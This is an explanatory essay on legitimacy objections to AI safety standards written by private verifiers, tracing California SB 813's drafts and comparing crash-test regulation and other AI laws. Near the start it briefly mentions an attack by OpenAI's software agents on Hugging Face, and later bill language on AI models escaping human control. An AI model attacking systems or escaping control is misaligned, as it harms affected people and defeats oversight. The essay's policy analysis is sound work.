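# Legitimacy objections to AI safety standards written by private verifiers

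## What private verifiers are and what it means to write a standard

Several American laws and bills let private organisations check whether AI systems are safe, and some let those organisations choose the standards they apply. Critics say this gives decisions about values to people voters cannot remove, and invites rules that suit the industry. Defenders answer that government still sets the goals, and that public comment, official approval and mixed governing boards can constrain those who write the rules.

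A private verifier is a non-government organisation that assesses whether an AI developer or system meets a safety standard. METR, a non-profit that tests the most capable AI models, already does this kind of work. In 2026 it investigated an attack by OpenAI's software agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The inquiry used about $400,000 worth of credits for running OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), and OpenAI supplied them free.

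Recent American laws and bills use the name independent verification organisation, or IVO, for a private verifier that government has designated or licensed. California put the term into law when its governor signed Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) on 9 September 2026. The bill's 2025 versions had called such a body a multistakeholder regulatory organisation, or MRO. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind a companion law, gave the basic argument for having verifiers in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*: "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework." Critics of private standard-writing can accept that argument, but they dispute who should decide what verifiers check and what counts as passing.

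### Four decisions in a safety check

Any safety check involves four decisions. Someone chooses the outcome, the result that government demands, such as a maximum level of risk, without saying how to measure or reach it. Someone writes the standard, which is the set of criteria, tests and thresholds for deciding whether the outcome counts as met. Someone settles the test method, which covers the equipment, set-up and way of taking measurements. Finally, someone gives a verdict on a particular product. A certification is a verifier's formal finding that a system or developer meets the standard.

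In US crash testing, different bodies make these decisions. Congress set the outcome in the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which calls for standards that meet the need for motor vehicle safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, writes the standards. In one test under its Standard No. 208, a car carrying a belted dummy the size of an average adult man crashes at up to 35 miles per hour. Certain injury measurements, such as how far the dummy's chest compresses, must not exceed set limits. The agency also writes the procedure for preparing the car and reading the instruments.

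Carmakers, though, certify their own cars. NHTSA does not approve cars before sale, as it explained in a notice on its test procedures (NHTSA, 2020). A manufacturer may base its certification on simulations or engineering analysis if it takes reasonable care. NHTSA then buys some of the certified cars and tests them itself.

That notice came out of a problem with the test method. In a 2016 letter, NHTSA had told Google that a manufacturer could not validly certify a car unless the agency could run its own test procedures on it. Google had asked about a car with no steering wheel, and the test for electronic stability control uses a machine that turns the steering wheel. The test method therefore in effect required a car to have a steering wheel, although NHTSA had never adopted that as a safety requirement. In 2020 NHTSA decided that it had misread the Act and withdrew that part of the letter.

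The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a private non-profit that three insurance associations founded in 1959. It began rating cars in 1995 to fill gaps in government testing. Its staff pick the types of crash that research links to the most injuries and deaths, decide what counts as "good" or "poor", run the tests and publish the results.

Fathom is a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification organizations (IVOs). In *The Solution to the Preemption vs Patchwork Debate*, it proposes that government set goals for AI safety and risk, and that IVOs develop the technical criteria for measuring whether a company has met those goals.

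| Decision | Federal crash rule | IIHS rating | Fathom's IVO proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Congress | IIHS | Government |
| Standard | NHTSA | IIHS | IVO |
| Test method | NHTSA for its own checks, the carmaker for certification | IIHS | IVO |
| Verdict | Carmaker, subject to NHTSA's checks | IIHS | IVO |

### How much an outcome leaves open

Whether Fathom's division of labour separates politics from engineering depends on how precisely the outcome is defined. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a system in which governments license private regulators and hold them to public goals. A goal can be a metric, such as how often a bank's system approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a "reasonably low" incidence of accidents in self-driving cars. A legislature that sets a number and a way of counting has made most of the value judgement itself.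 If it asks only for a "reasonably low" incidence, whoever writes the standard decides how many accidents are tolerable.

AI law relies heavily on the second kind of phrase. The 2025 versions of SB 813 asked an MRO for a plan ensuring "acceptable mitigation of risk" from threats that included biological weapons and AI models escaping human control. To turn "acceptable" into a test for biological weapons risk, a verifier must decide whether to measure the help a model gives to a novice or to a trained biologist, how much help is too much, and how many failures in a thousand attempts still count as a pass. Biologists can inform these choices but cannot settle them on technical grounds alone, because a stricter threshold reduces the risk to everybody else but burdens developers and legitimate researchers. Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that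 principles such as fairness are largely unobjectionable in the abstract, but applying them in a given context requires contestable value judgements and unavoidable trade-offs.

Car safety offers an unusually clear example of a standard that covered only part of the outcome people wanted, which was safe occupants. In 2012, IIHS introduced a test in which only the outer edge of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. It added a passenger-side test in 2017. In between, some carmakers strengthened the side that was tested. Jalopnik's *How Your Car Gets Crash Tested* gives the example of the 2015 Toyota RAV4, which rated "Good" for the driver and "Poor" for the front passenger.

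Standards written by public bodies can have the same problem. Svensson (2026), in *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, notes that both regulation and consumer testing use the average male to represent the average adult. Svensson ran rear-impact tests at 16 km/h with an average male and an average female dummy, using two seats whose real-world record on neck injuries differed between the sexes. The two dummies responded noticeably differently, so a result for one could not stand in for the other. Two seats are a small sample, but they are enough to show that choosing a dummy also means choosing whose neck the test protects. Public testing was also slow to cover pedestrians. NHTSA published its first results on pedestrian protection only in September 2026, in *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*, whereas IIHS, the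 private body, had started rating cars on whether their automatic brakes stop for pedestrians before the Covid pandemic.

The objection that private people are making public choices therefore applies mainly to verifiers that write their own standards. A private laboratory that a carmaker hires to run the federal test under No. 208 applies a standard that a public agency wrote. Critics can ask whether the laboratory is competent and honest, and whether the customer's money sways it, but the agency decided how much chest compression is too much. IIHS made such decisions itself for its own ratings, and an IVO that writes its own criteria would be in the same position.

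A vague standard blurs the line between writing a standard and applying it. American courts have read the Safety Act as requiring tests that determine compliance "by objective measurements and without recourse to any subjective determination". If an AI standard required only "adequate" safeguards, each verifier would have to write much of the standard while claiming only to apply it.

### How a voluntary standard gains public force

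SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO, and Fathom also describes its scheme as voluntary, with certification as a seal of approval. But a voluntary standard can come to bind people in several ways, including some who never chose it. Its democratic legitimacy can therefore matter even though companies are free to ignore it.

The courts are the most direct. Someone who sues a developer over an injury usually has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and a certificate can bear on that question with very different weight. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the summaries of successive versions of the bill, which between them cover most of the range:

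- An early version made certification by an MRO an affirmative defence. A developer that proved its system was certified at the time of the injury could defeat the claim.
- A later one created a rebuttable presumption. The court would assume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have to prove otherwise.
- The signed law, in the text that GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) carries, makes an audit performed to a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

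The first version would have largely replaced the court's judgement with the verifier's standard, while the last makes the standard one piece of evidence among others. How much it will count is uncertain. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), a law-firm summary, calls the exact meaning of the phrase unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. In every version, the standard is not voluntary for the person on the other side of the lawsuit, who had no part in the developer's decision to seek certification.

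If a government department buys only certified systems, a company that wants the contract must meet the standard, even if no legislature has voted on it. Insurers can produce a similar effect by refusing to cover uncertified developers or charging them more, particularly where customers or lenders require insurance.

A presumption of compliance goes further, because it ties the standard to a legal duty. European Union product law uses such presumptions widely. A private standards body drafts a harmonised standard at the European Commission's request, and a product that meets it is presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirements. A manufacturer may comply in another way, but must then demonstrate compliance without the presumption. The extra cost and uncertainty can be enough to make most manufacturers follow the standard, even though it is optional.

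A private test can influence manufacturers without any legal backing. About half of the cars in the first IIHS tests were rated marginal or poor, according to IIHS's *Who we are*, and virtually every model since the 2013 model year has earned a good rating in that original test. Buyers consult the ratings, so manufacturers design for the tests. Private tests may also lead to government regulation. IIHS says its bumper tests led to the first federal bumper standard, which is plausible, though it is IIHS's own account of its influence.

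### Three tests of legitimacy

People bound by a standard they never agreed to can reasonably ask why they should accept it. A rule is legitimate when the people it binds or affects have good reason to accept it, even if they would have chosen a different one. Political scientists commonly look for that reason in three places. Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, separated input legitimacy from output legitimacy. Input legitimacy depends on whether citizens could shape the decision, directly or through representatives. Output legitimacy depends on whether the rule solves the problem and serves the people it affects. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process between the two is fair and open, hears those with a stake, and makes the decision-makers explain themselves.

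NHTSA and IIHS differ in their input, throughput and output legitimacy. Congress gave NHTSA its task and can take it away, which gives the public some distant input. NHTSA's 2020 notice also invited public comments and promised a public response to the major concerns, which counts towards throughput. Drivers have no comparable hold over IIHS, which insurers created and fund, so its claim to legitimacy rests on output. American road deaths have fallen since 1979 although people drive more, and IIHS attributes much of the improvement to safer vehicles. Seat-belt laws and other changes also played a part, but carmakers have repeatedly failed a new test and then redesigned their cars to pass it, which is strong evidence that the ratings helped.

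Two common complaints about private standards, democratic deficit and capture, describe different failings. A democratic deficit is a failure of input, in which citizens or their representatives lack control over rules that bind or affect them. Hadfield and Clark use the term for heavy reliance on industry to supply technical standards, which leaves values-based decisions to private actors who answer to no electorate. Capture occurs when a rule-maker is steered towards the interests of those it regulates. It usually enters the procedure through funding, staffing or privileged access, and the damage appears in the output.

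A standard-setter can have a democratic deficit without being unduly influenced by the companies it oversees, and the reverse is also possible. IIHS has a democratic deficit, but it is funded by insurers, who want fewer injuries because they pay for them, and not by the carmakers it rates. A government agency can answer to elected politicians and still be unduly influenced by the companies it oversees. An AI verifier may have both problems, since SB 813 lets an IVO charge market-rate fees to the developer it assesses, provided the payment does not depend on the result. Other complaints concern neither problem. BSA, a software-industry association, opposed SB 813 partly because it thought the bill did too little to ensure that IVOs were competent. The state could address that complaint with stricter entry requirements without giving citizens any more say over the standards.

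Good results can make up for giving people no say in a standard only to the extent that someone can observe those results. Outsiders can do so for cars because a sister organisation of IIHS collects claims data from companies that hold over 85% of the American market for private passenger vehicle insurance. If a rating failed to track real injuries, the mismatch would eventually appear in that data. But the gravest harms that AI standards are meant to prevent are rare or have never happened, so a few years without them would be little evidence of whether a threshold was right. A verifier that writes its own AI standard will therefore find it much harder than IIHS did to earn acceptance through its record, and will have more need to show who had a say in the standard and how openly it was written.

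## Who writes the standards under California's SB 813 and other American laws

The authorship of the standards changed several times while SB 813 was before the California legislature. Over about eighteen months the bill's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, first gave the work to private bodies. He then added a state commission to review what they wrote, later had the commission write the standards itself, and finally dropped the commission. The bill had started in February 2025 as a proposal about how long occupational therapists must keep client records, and McNerney replaced that text with an AI scheme on 26 March. CalMatters publishes the successive versions with the votes and committee analyses. The main versions compare as follows:

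| Version | Who writes the standard | Who approves it | Legal benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Each MRO | The Attorney General accepts or refuses the MRO's plan but cannot modify it | Certification is an affirmative defence (from May 2025, a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care) |
| January 2026 | Each IVO | A state commission accepts or refuses the IVO's plan but cannot modify it | None |
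| June 2026 | The state commission | The commission | None at first; from July, an audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| Signed Act, September 2026 | Each IVO proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methodologies | The Government Operations Agency designates the IVO; the Act provides for no separate approval of its standard | An audit to an "identified" standard is relevant but not conclusive |

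### March 2025: private standards and a defence in court

An organisation applying to become an MRO had to send the Attorney General a plan covering ten matters, including how it would audit AI systems, how it would deal with dangers such as cyberattacks and malign persuasion, and which updates to a model would require a new certificate. The Attorney General then had to decide whether the plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", based partly on the applicant's staff, methods and independence from the AI industry. The Attorney General also had to consider whether the applicant had an adequate plan "to develop measurable standards" for judging developers.

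The Attorney General would therefore have approved an MRO's plan for writing standards, and the MRO could have written the standards after its designation without submitting them for approval. The MRO had to follow its plan, and the Attorney General could revoke its designation if it systematically failed to do so or if a system it had certified caused significant harm. But the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) noted that the bill did not explain how the Attorney General would learn of such failures, other than from the MRO's annual report and its audit of itself.

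The bill also barred the Attorney General from modifying a plan. An Attorney General who liked most of a plan but thought its approach to cyberattacks too lenient would have had to accept the whole plan or refuse it. Refusal can push an applicant to revise its plan and try again, but that pressure would have been weaker here because the Attorney General had to designate at least one MRO and few organisations were likely to qualify. Three advocacy groups that opposed the bill, including the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, thought it appeared to require a designation even if no applicant met the minimum requirements.

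This bar was consistent with the bill's opening findings, which favored "semiprivate standards organizations with sector-specific expertise" over government agencies on the ground that such organizations' standards could evolve quickly with the technology. An Attorney General who rewrote plans would have helped write the standards, and the bill's supporters wanted experts to do that.

Amendments made on 1 May 2025 would have required the Attorney General to adopt regulations, with input from stakeholders, setting minimum requirements for plans. The Attorney General still could not have changed an individual plan, but could have told every applicant in advance what a plan had to contain.

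Fathom was the bill's sponsor, which in California means an outside group that puts a bill forward and campaigns for it. It also hoped to become an MRO. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, Fathom estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the necessary expertise. The three advocacy groups doubted whether any American organisation except perhaps Fathom could meet the requirements.

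If the bill had passed in that form, Fathom might have written safety standards under a law it had proposed, with few rivals for the role. This conflict of interest gave opponents a concrete reason to distrust the arrangement. It does not show that Fathom would have written lax standards, and the committee knew before voting that Fathom wanted the role. Fathom could also apply for designation under the signed Act if it conducted AI audits and met the state's criteria.

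Who wrote the standards mattered far more because of the certificate's effect in court. Under the March text, certification was an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The defence also covered companies that used a developer's certified product. The committee's staff gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could have held neither the company nor the developer liable. Their right to compensation would have depended on a standard that a private body had written and that the Attorney General could not amend.

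McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption, and the May text included it. The presumption covered only developers, so the car company in the example would have lost its protection. A court could also set the presumption aside if there was contrary evidence, although the bill did not specify how much. The private standard would still have shaped the case from the start.

The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill by 10 votes to 0. The Senate Appropriations Committee then held it on 23 May 2025, and it went no further that year.

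### January 2026: the commission as reviewer

Senator Jerry McNerney revived SB 813 on 5 January 2026. In the new version, multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs) became independent verification organizations (IVOs). A new California AI Standards and Safety Commission, whose members could not work for AI companies, would have designated them instead of the Attorney General. The commission would also have analysed and compared standards from IVOs and other bodies, identified gaps, and kept a public register of IVOs and the standards they reported.

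The name might suggest that the commission would write standards, but in this version the IVOs still did so. For each risk that an applicant wanted to verify, its plan had to include:

- a proposed definition of acceptable levels of risk;
- metrics for determining whether a system stayed within them;
- target levels for those metrics, with the data behind them;
- a procedure for checking that certified systems continued to meet the targets.

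Suppose an applicant wanted to verify that chatbots do not encourage self-harm. It might have defined acceptable risk by comparison with the advice a trained counsellor would give, chosen the share of harmful replies in a set of test conversations as its metric, and proposed a target of one in ten thousand. The commission would have seen this before deciding whether to designate the applicant. In 2025 the Attorney General could have approved an MRO without seeing any threshold, so the January version offered better public scrutiny.

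However, it also made explicit that private bodies had a role in the value judgement. The state required "acceptable mitigation of risk", and the IVO proposed what "acceptable" meant. The commission still could not modify plans, so if it thought that one in a hundred thousand was the right target for the chatbots, it could not insert that figure. The bill also did not require IVOs to agree with one another, so the commission could have designated several with different definitions of acceptable risk.

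The Senate floor analysis of 23 January wrongly lists a power for IVOs to adopt regulations "as necessary", which would have let private organisations make binding law. The bill's text and its official digest both gave that power to the commission, whose regulations could have covered minimum requirements for plans, conflicts of interest and fees. This version was still a step back from May 2025, when the bill required the Attorney General to set minimum requirements for plans, because the commission could choose not to set them.

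The January version also removed the rebuttable presumption, which left developers with no special benefit in court. TechNet, a technology trade association, complained that the scheme lacked clear incentives. Certification could still have mattered to customers. The commission could also have recommended purchasing requirements to state agencies, drawing on the IVOs' standards, and this might have brought a private standard into government contracts. The Senate passed the bill 31 to 7 on 27 January.

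### June 2026: the commission as author

On 16 June McNerney moved the writing of standards to the state. The commission, now with seven members and housed in the Business and Consumer Services Agency, would "develop standards for the assessment of AI systems and models" in two tiers. Minimum compliance standards would determine whether a system met the safety requirements of existing state law. Advanced safety standards would identify systems that went substantially beyond those requirements and followed emerging best practice.

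IVOs kept their name, but they would now be auditors with the expertise to apply the advanced standards. Staff of the Assembly privacy committee called them "super-auditors" in an analysis that CalMatters reproduces. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported the bill, welcomed having the commission set the standards and independent verifiers apply them. The main objection to verifiers writing the standards they enforce would have applied much less to this version.

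Private bodies would still have supplied much of the material for the standards. The commission had to evaluate existing standards and best practices from standards organisations, auditors and AI companies, and independent experts could submit their own advanced standards for it to consider. Amendments on 2 July required it to align its work with existing audit standards where practicable. But an outside draft would have become a state standard only if the commission adopted it.

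The commission would also have made the hardest value judgement, because its standards had to contain criteria for deciding whether a system's risk was "appropriate" given its purpose, its foreseeable uses and misuses, the people it affected, and the severity and likelihood of harm. "Appropriate" is no more precise than "acceptable", but a public body would have decided what it meant, and the July amendments required the criteria to be "objective and clearly defined".

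Those amendments also introduced the rule on audits as evidence, which is still in the signed Act. At that stage, a court could easily have found the relevant standard, because the commission had to publish each one with its date, the type of system it covered and the state law it applied to.

Having the state write the standards had practical drawbacks. Staff of the Assembly Appropriations Committee expected continuing costs, likely to total tens of millions of dollars. The state would have needed outside AI experts under contract to turn working groups' advice into standards, and staff to take those standards through rulemaking and keep them up to date. The Business and Consumer Services Agency was also new, having opened on 1 July 2026.

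The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It contrasted the commission with established standards bodies, which convene thousands of specialists over many years. This objection about capacity is fair, and the plan to hire outside experts is a partial admission of it. A public body can be legally responsible for a standard even when outsiders supply most of the knowledge in it, but it needs enough expertise of its own to reject a bad draft.

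The California Department of Technology warned that two bodies working on the same subject could produce competing recommendations and standards. The department already had to make recommendations about the definitions in SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models.

On 24 August McNerney removed the commission and both tiers of standards, which left the bill without state-written standards. Cost and opposition are plausible reasons, but neither he nor the committees gave a reason in the published analyses. The Assembly suspended a rule and took the bill out of committee the same day. Policy committees in both houses had held hearings on earlier designs, but none held a hearing on the new text. After more changes on 26 August, the Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August and the Senate agreed by 37 to 0.

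### The signed Act: the state chooses the verifier

SB 813 became Chapter 179 of California's statutes for 2026. Some accounts still describe an earlier version. GovBuddy, for example, has the correct text of the Act, but its summary still includes the commission, which is not in the final Act.

The Act gives three main tasks to the Government Operations Agency, an existing part of the state government. By 1 January 2028, the agency must set application requirements for IVOs, write the criteria for designating them, and establish procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These tasks all concern the verifiers, and the agency does not have to write a standard that an AI system must meet.

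The applicant does most of that work and must submit "the benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies the IVO proposes using". The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess risks and identify suitable metrics, employs people with enough technical expertise, and is independent of the companies it assesses. An applicant could satisfy all these points and still choose a threshold that many Californians would think too lenient.

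The state's control over the standards will depend on how the agency writes the criteria and which applicants it designates. The listed criteria are a minimum, so the agency could add others. It might require every IVO that tests for cyberattack risk to use a particular published benchmark, or refuse applicants that do not justify their thresholds. It could also accept whatever competent applicants propose. The old bar on modifying plans is gone, but the Act does not expressly allow the agency to edit an applicant's methods.

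When it writes the criteria, the agency must also look at existing standards from government, standards organisations, auditors and AI companies. It will convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. In the June version, these groups would have advised on the "development and revision" of standards. Under the signed Act, they will give input on the "identification" of standards, which suggests they will help choose among existing ones.

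More fundamentally, the Act drops the general safety outcome that earlier versions included. The 2025 and January 2026 versions required acceptable mitigation of risk, and the June version required an appropriate level of risk. Under Fathom's proposal, government sets goals and IVOs work out how to measure them. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, described the June scheme in similar terms. The signed Act keeps the IVOs' role but does not have government set the goals.

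The Act defines a covered AI audit as one that examines the internal controls or processes a company needs to comply with state law. For such an audit, the law being complied with supplies the goal. But the Act does not require IVOs to conduct compliance audits. Anthropic, one of the Act's supporters, distinguished these audits from the work it wanted IVOs to do, which was to test the capabilities of advanced models and their potential for catastrophic harm. The Act does not set an acceptable level of risk for that work.

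The Act also gives IVOs less power than the bill's earlier versions did. It does not provide for certification, and an IVO cannot stop a developer from releasing a model. No developer has to hire an IVO, and under this Act a developer can ignore an IVO's standard if it dislikes it. The agency must post a statement that publishing its criteria is not an endorsement of any AI system.

The state may not learn that a designated IVO has changed its standard until after the change. Each year the IVO must send the agency and the legislature a summary of its standards and methodologies, with any changes to the information in its application, though it may redact sensitive material. The first report is due no sooner than twelve months after designation. The Act does not require an IVO to get approval before changing a benchmark or threshold, although the agency might impose such a condition through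 its own requirements. The agency's suspension procedures must take account of "failures to adhere to appropriate standards", but the Act does not specify which standards are appropriate.

### The meaning of an "identified" standard

The same uncertainty affects the Act's main legal consequence. An audit is relevant in a lawsuit if the auditor followed "a standard identified under this chapter". The July version referred to a standard *published* under the law, which plainly meant a standard published by the commission. With the commission gone, McNerney changed "published" to "identified", and the Act does not define "identified".

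On a narrow reading, identified standards are existing standards that the agency singles out while writing its criteria, which might include the risk-management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The term could also cover standards that emerge from the working groups. On the broadest reading, it would include an IVO's own methods once the agency had examined them in an application and granted the designation.

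These readings give different answers about who writes the standards that count in court. Under the narrow one, a public agency will at least have selected each standard, even if a private body drafted it. Under the broadest, a verifier could write a standard, audit a paying client against it, and have the audit count as evidence when someone sues that client. The narrow reading fits the wording better, because the Act uses "identify" for the agency's review of existing standards and "proposes" for an applicant's methods. But it also uses "identifying" for an IVO's choice of metrics, so the point is arguable. Courts will probably have little guidance until the agency has done its work.

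The clause does not require the audit to come from an IVO or make an audit automatically favourable to the developer. A developer might point to an audit as a sign of care, while an injured person might use it to show that the company knew about a danger and ignored it.

BSA, the software association, objected specifically to this clause, warning that the undefined standards would create uncertainty and might turn voluntary audits into an expectation. The concern is reasonable, because a jury that learns a company's competitors routinely commission audits may think a company without one is careless. The Act prevents liability "solely" for failing to comply with a standard, but a failure could still count alongside other evidence.

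The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, had opposed the March 2025 version. They argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed industry standards and decide whether those standards were good enough. The signed clause comes close to that position.

### Other states and Congress

Unlike California's Act, Illinois's SB 315, which became law in 2026, requires an independent audit every year. It applies to developers of large AI models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis on CalMatters.

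In American financial auditing, that phrase normally refers to standards written by the accounting profession, chiefly through the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, a private body. They govern how an auditor plans the work, gathers evidence and reports on it. They set no limit on how much help an AI model may give someone building a weapon. The words "best practices" might cover more specific material on AI, but little of it may exist yet. Four industry groups told California legislators that AI auditing had no comprehensive standards and barely existed as a profession, though they were opposing an audit bill and so had an interest in stressing the gap.

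In Illinois, the developer writes most of the safety content. It must create, publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. An auditor might find that a company faithfully followed a framework that allowed a great deal of risk. The objection to private authorship therefore applies more strongly to developers under this law than to verifiers.

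California's SB 53 also has developers write their own frameworks. An earlier version would have required an outside auditor to check each year whether a company was following its safety protocol, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

A federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, would divide the work among more bodies. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft in June 2026, and it was still a draft in August. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs and write the standards of practice they must follow. It would also develop guidelines and voluntary standards for evaluating and improving the security of AI systems.

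Large developers would have to retain a licensed IVO to check their compliance with the Act and assess whether their safety frameworks were adequate. Assessing adequacy takes more judgement. An IVO can check records to see whether a company ran the tests it promised, but it needs a standard to decide whether those were the right tests. The center's guidelines might provide one. Where they did not, the IVO would have to supply one, as it may have to under California's Act.

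Other states have begun to work on the same problem. In mid-2026, TechNet told California legislators about an IVO proposal in Ohio, HB 628, and a pilot programme in Connecticut under SB 5. It said the states were starting from different assumptions, and feared that developers would face several technically incompatible sets of "best practices".

Two California bills on companion chatbots, AB 2023 and SB 1119, offered a more public model as they stood in the summer of 2026, with elected officials writing both the rules for chatbots and the rules for auditing them. The legislature would set chatbot operators' duties, and the Attorney General would adopt professional standards for auditors by regulation. Private auditors would check each operator's compliance every year and would still have to interpret the law in difficult cases.

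## The case against letting verifiers write the standards they enforce

The two chatbot bills separate the people who write a standard from the people who check compliance with it. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* also presents separation as a strength of its IVO model, in which the "builder, tester, and standard-setter are three separate entities". The standard-setter there is the government, which sets the outcomes. In Fathom's *Independent oversight marketplace for AI*, however, IVOs "develop technical criteria". Those criteria mostly determine whether a system passes, so IVOs would also write much of the standard they test against.

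One objection to letting verifiers write the standards they enforce is that private verifiers have no right to decide how much risk the public bears. Another is that verifiers who compete for developers' business will write standards that developers like. Critics often raise both objections together, but a reform can answer one without answering the other.

### The accountability charge

In 2025 three Californian advocacy groups, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED), the Children's Advocacy Institute and TechEquity, wrote a joint letter against SB 813. The California Senate Judiciary Committee reproduced much of it. The groups objected to what they called the bill's "directive to privatize government regulatory authority" over a critical part of the economy and of people's lives. Set out in full, the charge runs as follows:

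1. A safety standard settles how much risk from AI the public has to bear.
2. Decisions of that kind belong to policymakers whom voters can remove.
3. Voters cannot remove the people who run a private verifier.
4. Therefore a law that leaves the standard to a private verifier privatises regulatory authority, and it is illegitimate even if the standard is good.

The last clause makes this an objection about democracy rather than about the quality of the standards. Suppose a verifier chose the same threshold for biological weapons risk that the legislature would have chosen. The critic would still object, because if an accident changed people's minds a year later, voters would have nobody to vote out and no way to change the threshold.

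The three groups stopped a little short of that conclusion. They wrote that any delegation to private entities would first require "much more clear and enforceable definitions and directives", which leaves room for delegation under tight instructions. They would have preferred lawmakers to regulate AI like any other product that can do substantial harm.

Some parts of a standard, such as the number of test conversations needed for a reliable estimate, are statistical questions and do not determine how much risk people bear. But the 2025 bill also let the MRO choose the pass mark, with very little guidance. The California Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby, opposed the bill. It requested objective criteria in place of "acceptable mitigation of risk" and asked what "heightened care" meant. Consumer advocates agreed with the Chamber on little else, but they could not tell what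 the bill's central phrases required either, so whoever defined those phrases would have been making policy.

The claim that such decisions belong to policymakers whom voters can remove is harder to defend if taken literally, because it would rule out much of ordinary government. Voters cannot remove the NHTSA staff who decide how far a crash dummy's chest may compress, or the jurors who decide whether a company took reasonable care. A more workable version would require that voters choose officials who can correct or replace whoever writes the rule.

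Defenders can reply that MROs would have been part of such a chain. Californians elect their Attorney General, who would have designated the MROs, could have revoked a designation, and would have reviewed each MRO again when its designation expired after three years. In Fathom's *Open letter the merits of SB 813*, supporters described experts who would write strong standards "while still being accountable to government leaders".

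The three groups thought the chain was too weak, with good reason given the bill's wording. A misleading plan would have been grounds for revoking the designation only if it was "materially" misleading, and occasional departures from the plan or lesser harms would not have led to revocation. The committee's staff added that the bill set no threshold for how independent of the industry an MRO had to be.

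Revocation could also have come too late for people already hurt. The groups imagined an armed AI drone accidentally bringing down a passenger plane. If an MRO had certified the system, the developer would have kept its defence in court even if the Attorney General had already taken steps to revoke that MRO's designation. The power to remove an MRO is a weaker check on the standards it writes if those standards keep their legal effect during the removal process.

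The charge is therefore stronger when a law gives the standard more force. Few people think IIHS needs a mandate from voters to rate cars, because a poor rating takes away nobody's rights. Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, a private standard could have defeated an injured person's claim. The charge is much weaker against the signed Act, which lets a court hear about an audit and give it little weight. It would become stronger again if insurers, public buyers or later laws began to require an IVO's approval.

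The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation, had joined the bill's opponents by January 2026. The California Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) lists it without its reasons, so its opposition is not evidence for the accountability charge in particular. The joint letter's signatories are on the same list, although the version of the bill it covers no longer gave developers the protection in court that they had attacked first. They may have objected to privatisation in its own right, or staff may have carried the names over, since the same document repeats cost estimates for the abandoned 2025 scheme.

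Business groups have raised a related complaint about standards written by a public body. In June 2026, when McNerney's bill assigned the writing of standards to a state commission, the Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill did not make clear whether the commission had to follow the Administrative Procedure Act. That law requires notice and comment and allows courts to review the result. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), the Chamber warned of "quasi-regulatory standards" written outside those safeguards. Encode, an advocacy group, wanted the legislature to appoint some of the commissioners to keep any one branch of government from having undue influence, and McNerney agreed to give each house one appointment. These objections suggest that public status alone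 does not secure accountability, and that voters also need a way to learn of a standard, object to it and get it changed.

### The charge that standards will suit the industry

The second charge starts from money. Under SB 813, developers choose their verifier and pay its fee. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that its sponsors introduced in July 2026 as the successor to the Great American AI Act draft, would require the largest developers to retain a licensed IVO. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, expects developers to select and pay the verifier under that kind of scheme too. Weil is a law professor and a fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation that republished the essay. The argument has five steps:

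1. Developers choose the verifier that assesses them, and they pay it.
2. A verifier needs to win clients and wants to keep them.
3. Developers prefer a verifier whose standard is cheaper to meet.
4. A verifier that writes its own standard can win clients by lowering it.
5. Therefore competition between verifiers will push standards towards what the industry wants.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff wrote in 2025 that MROs competing for business would be "incentivized to lower standards to appeal to potential clients". They said that the bill "could arguably" create a race to the bottom, and doubted that the Attorney General had the capacity to monitor the MROs. Weil compares IVOs with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies could shop for the agency most likely to approve the securities they issued.

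A verifier can loosen its own standard without being corrupt. It might raise the permitted rate of harmful replies from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand because it sincerely believes the old figure was impractical, particularly after several clients have said so. An inspector can prove that an auditor reported a false measurement by repeating it, but a verifier that changes the standard has made no false statement for an inspector to find.

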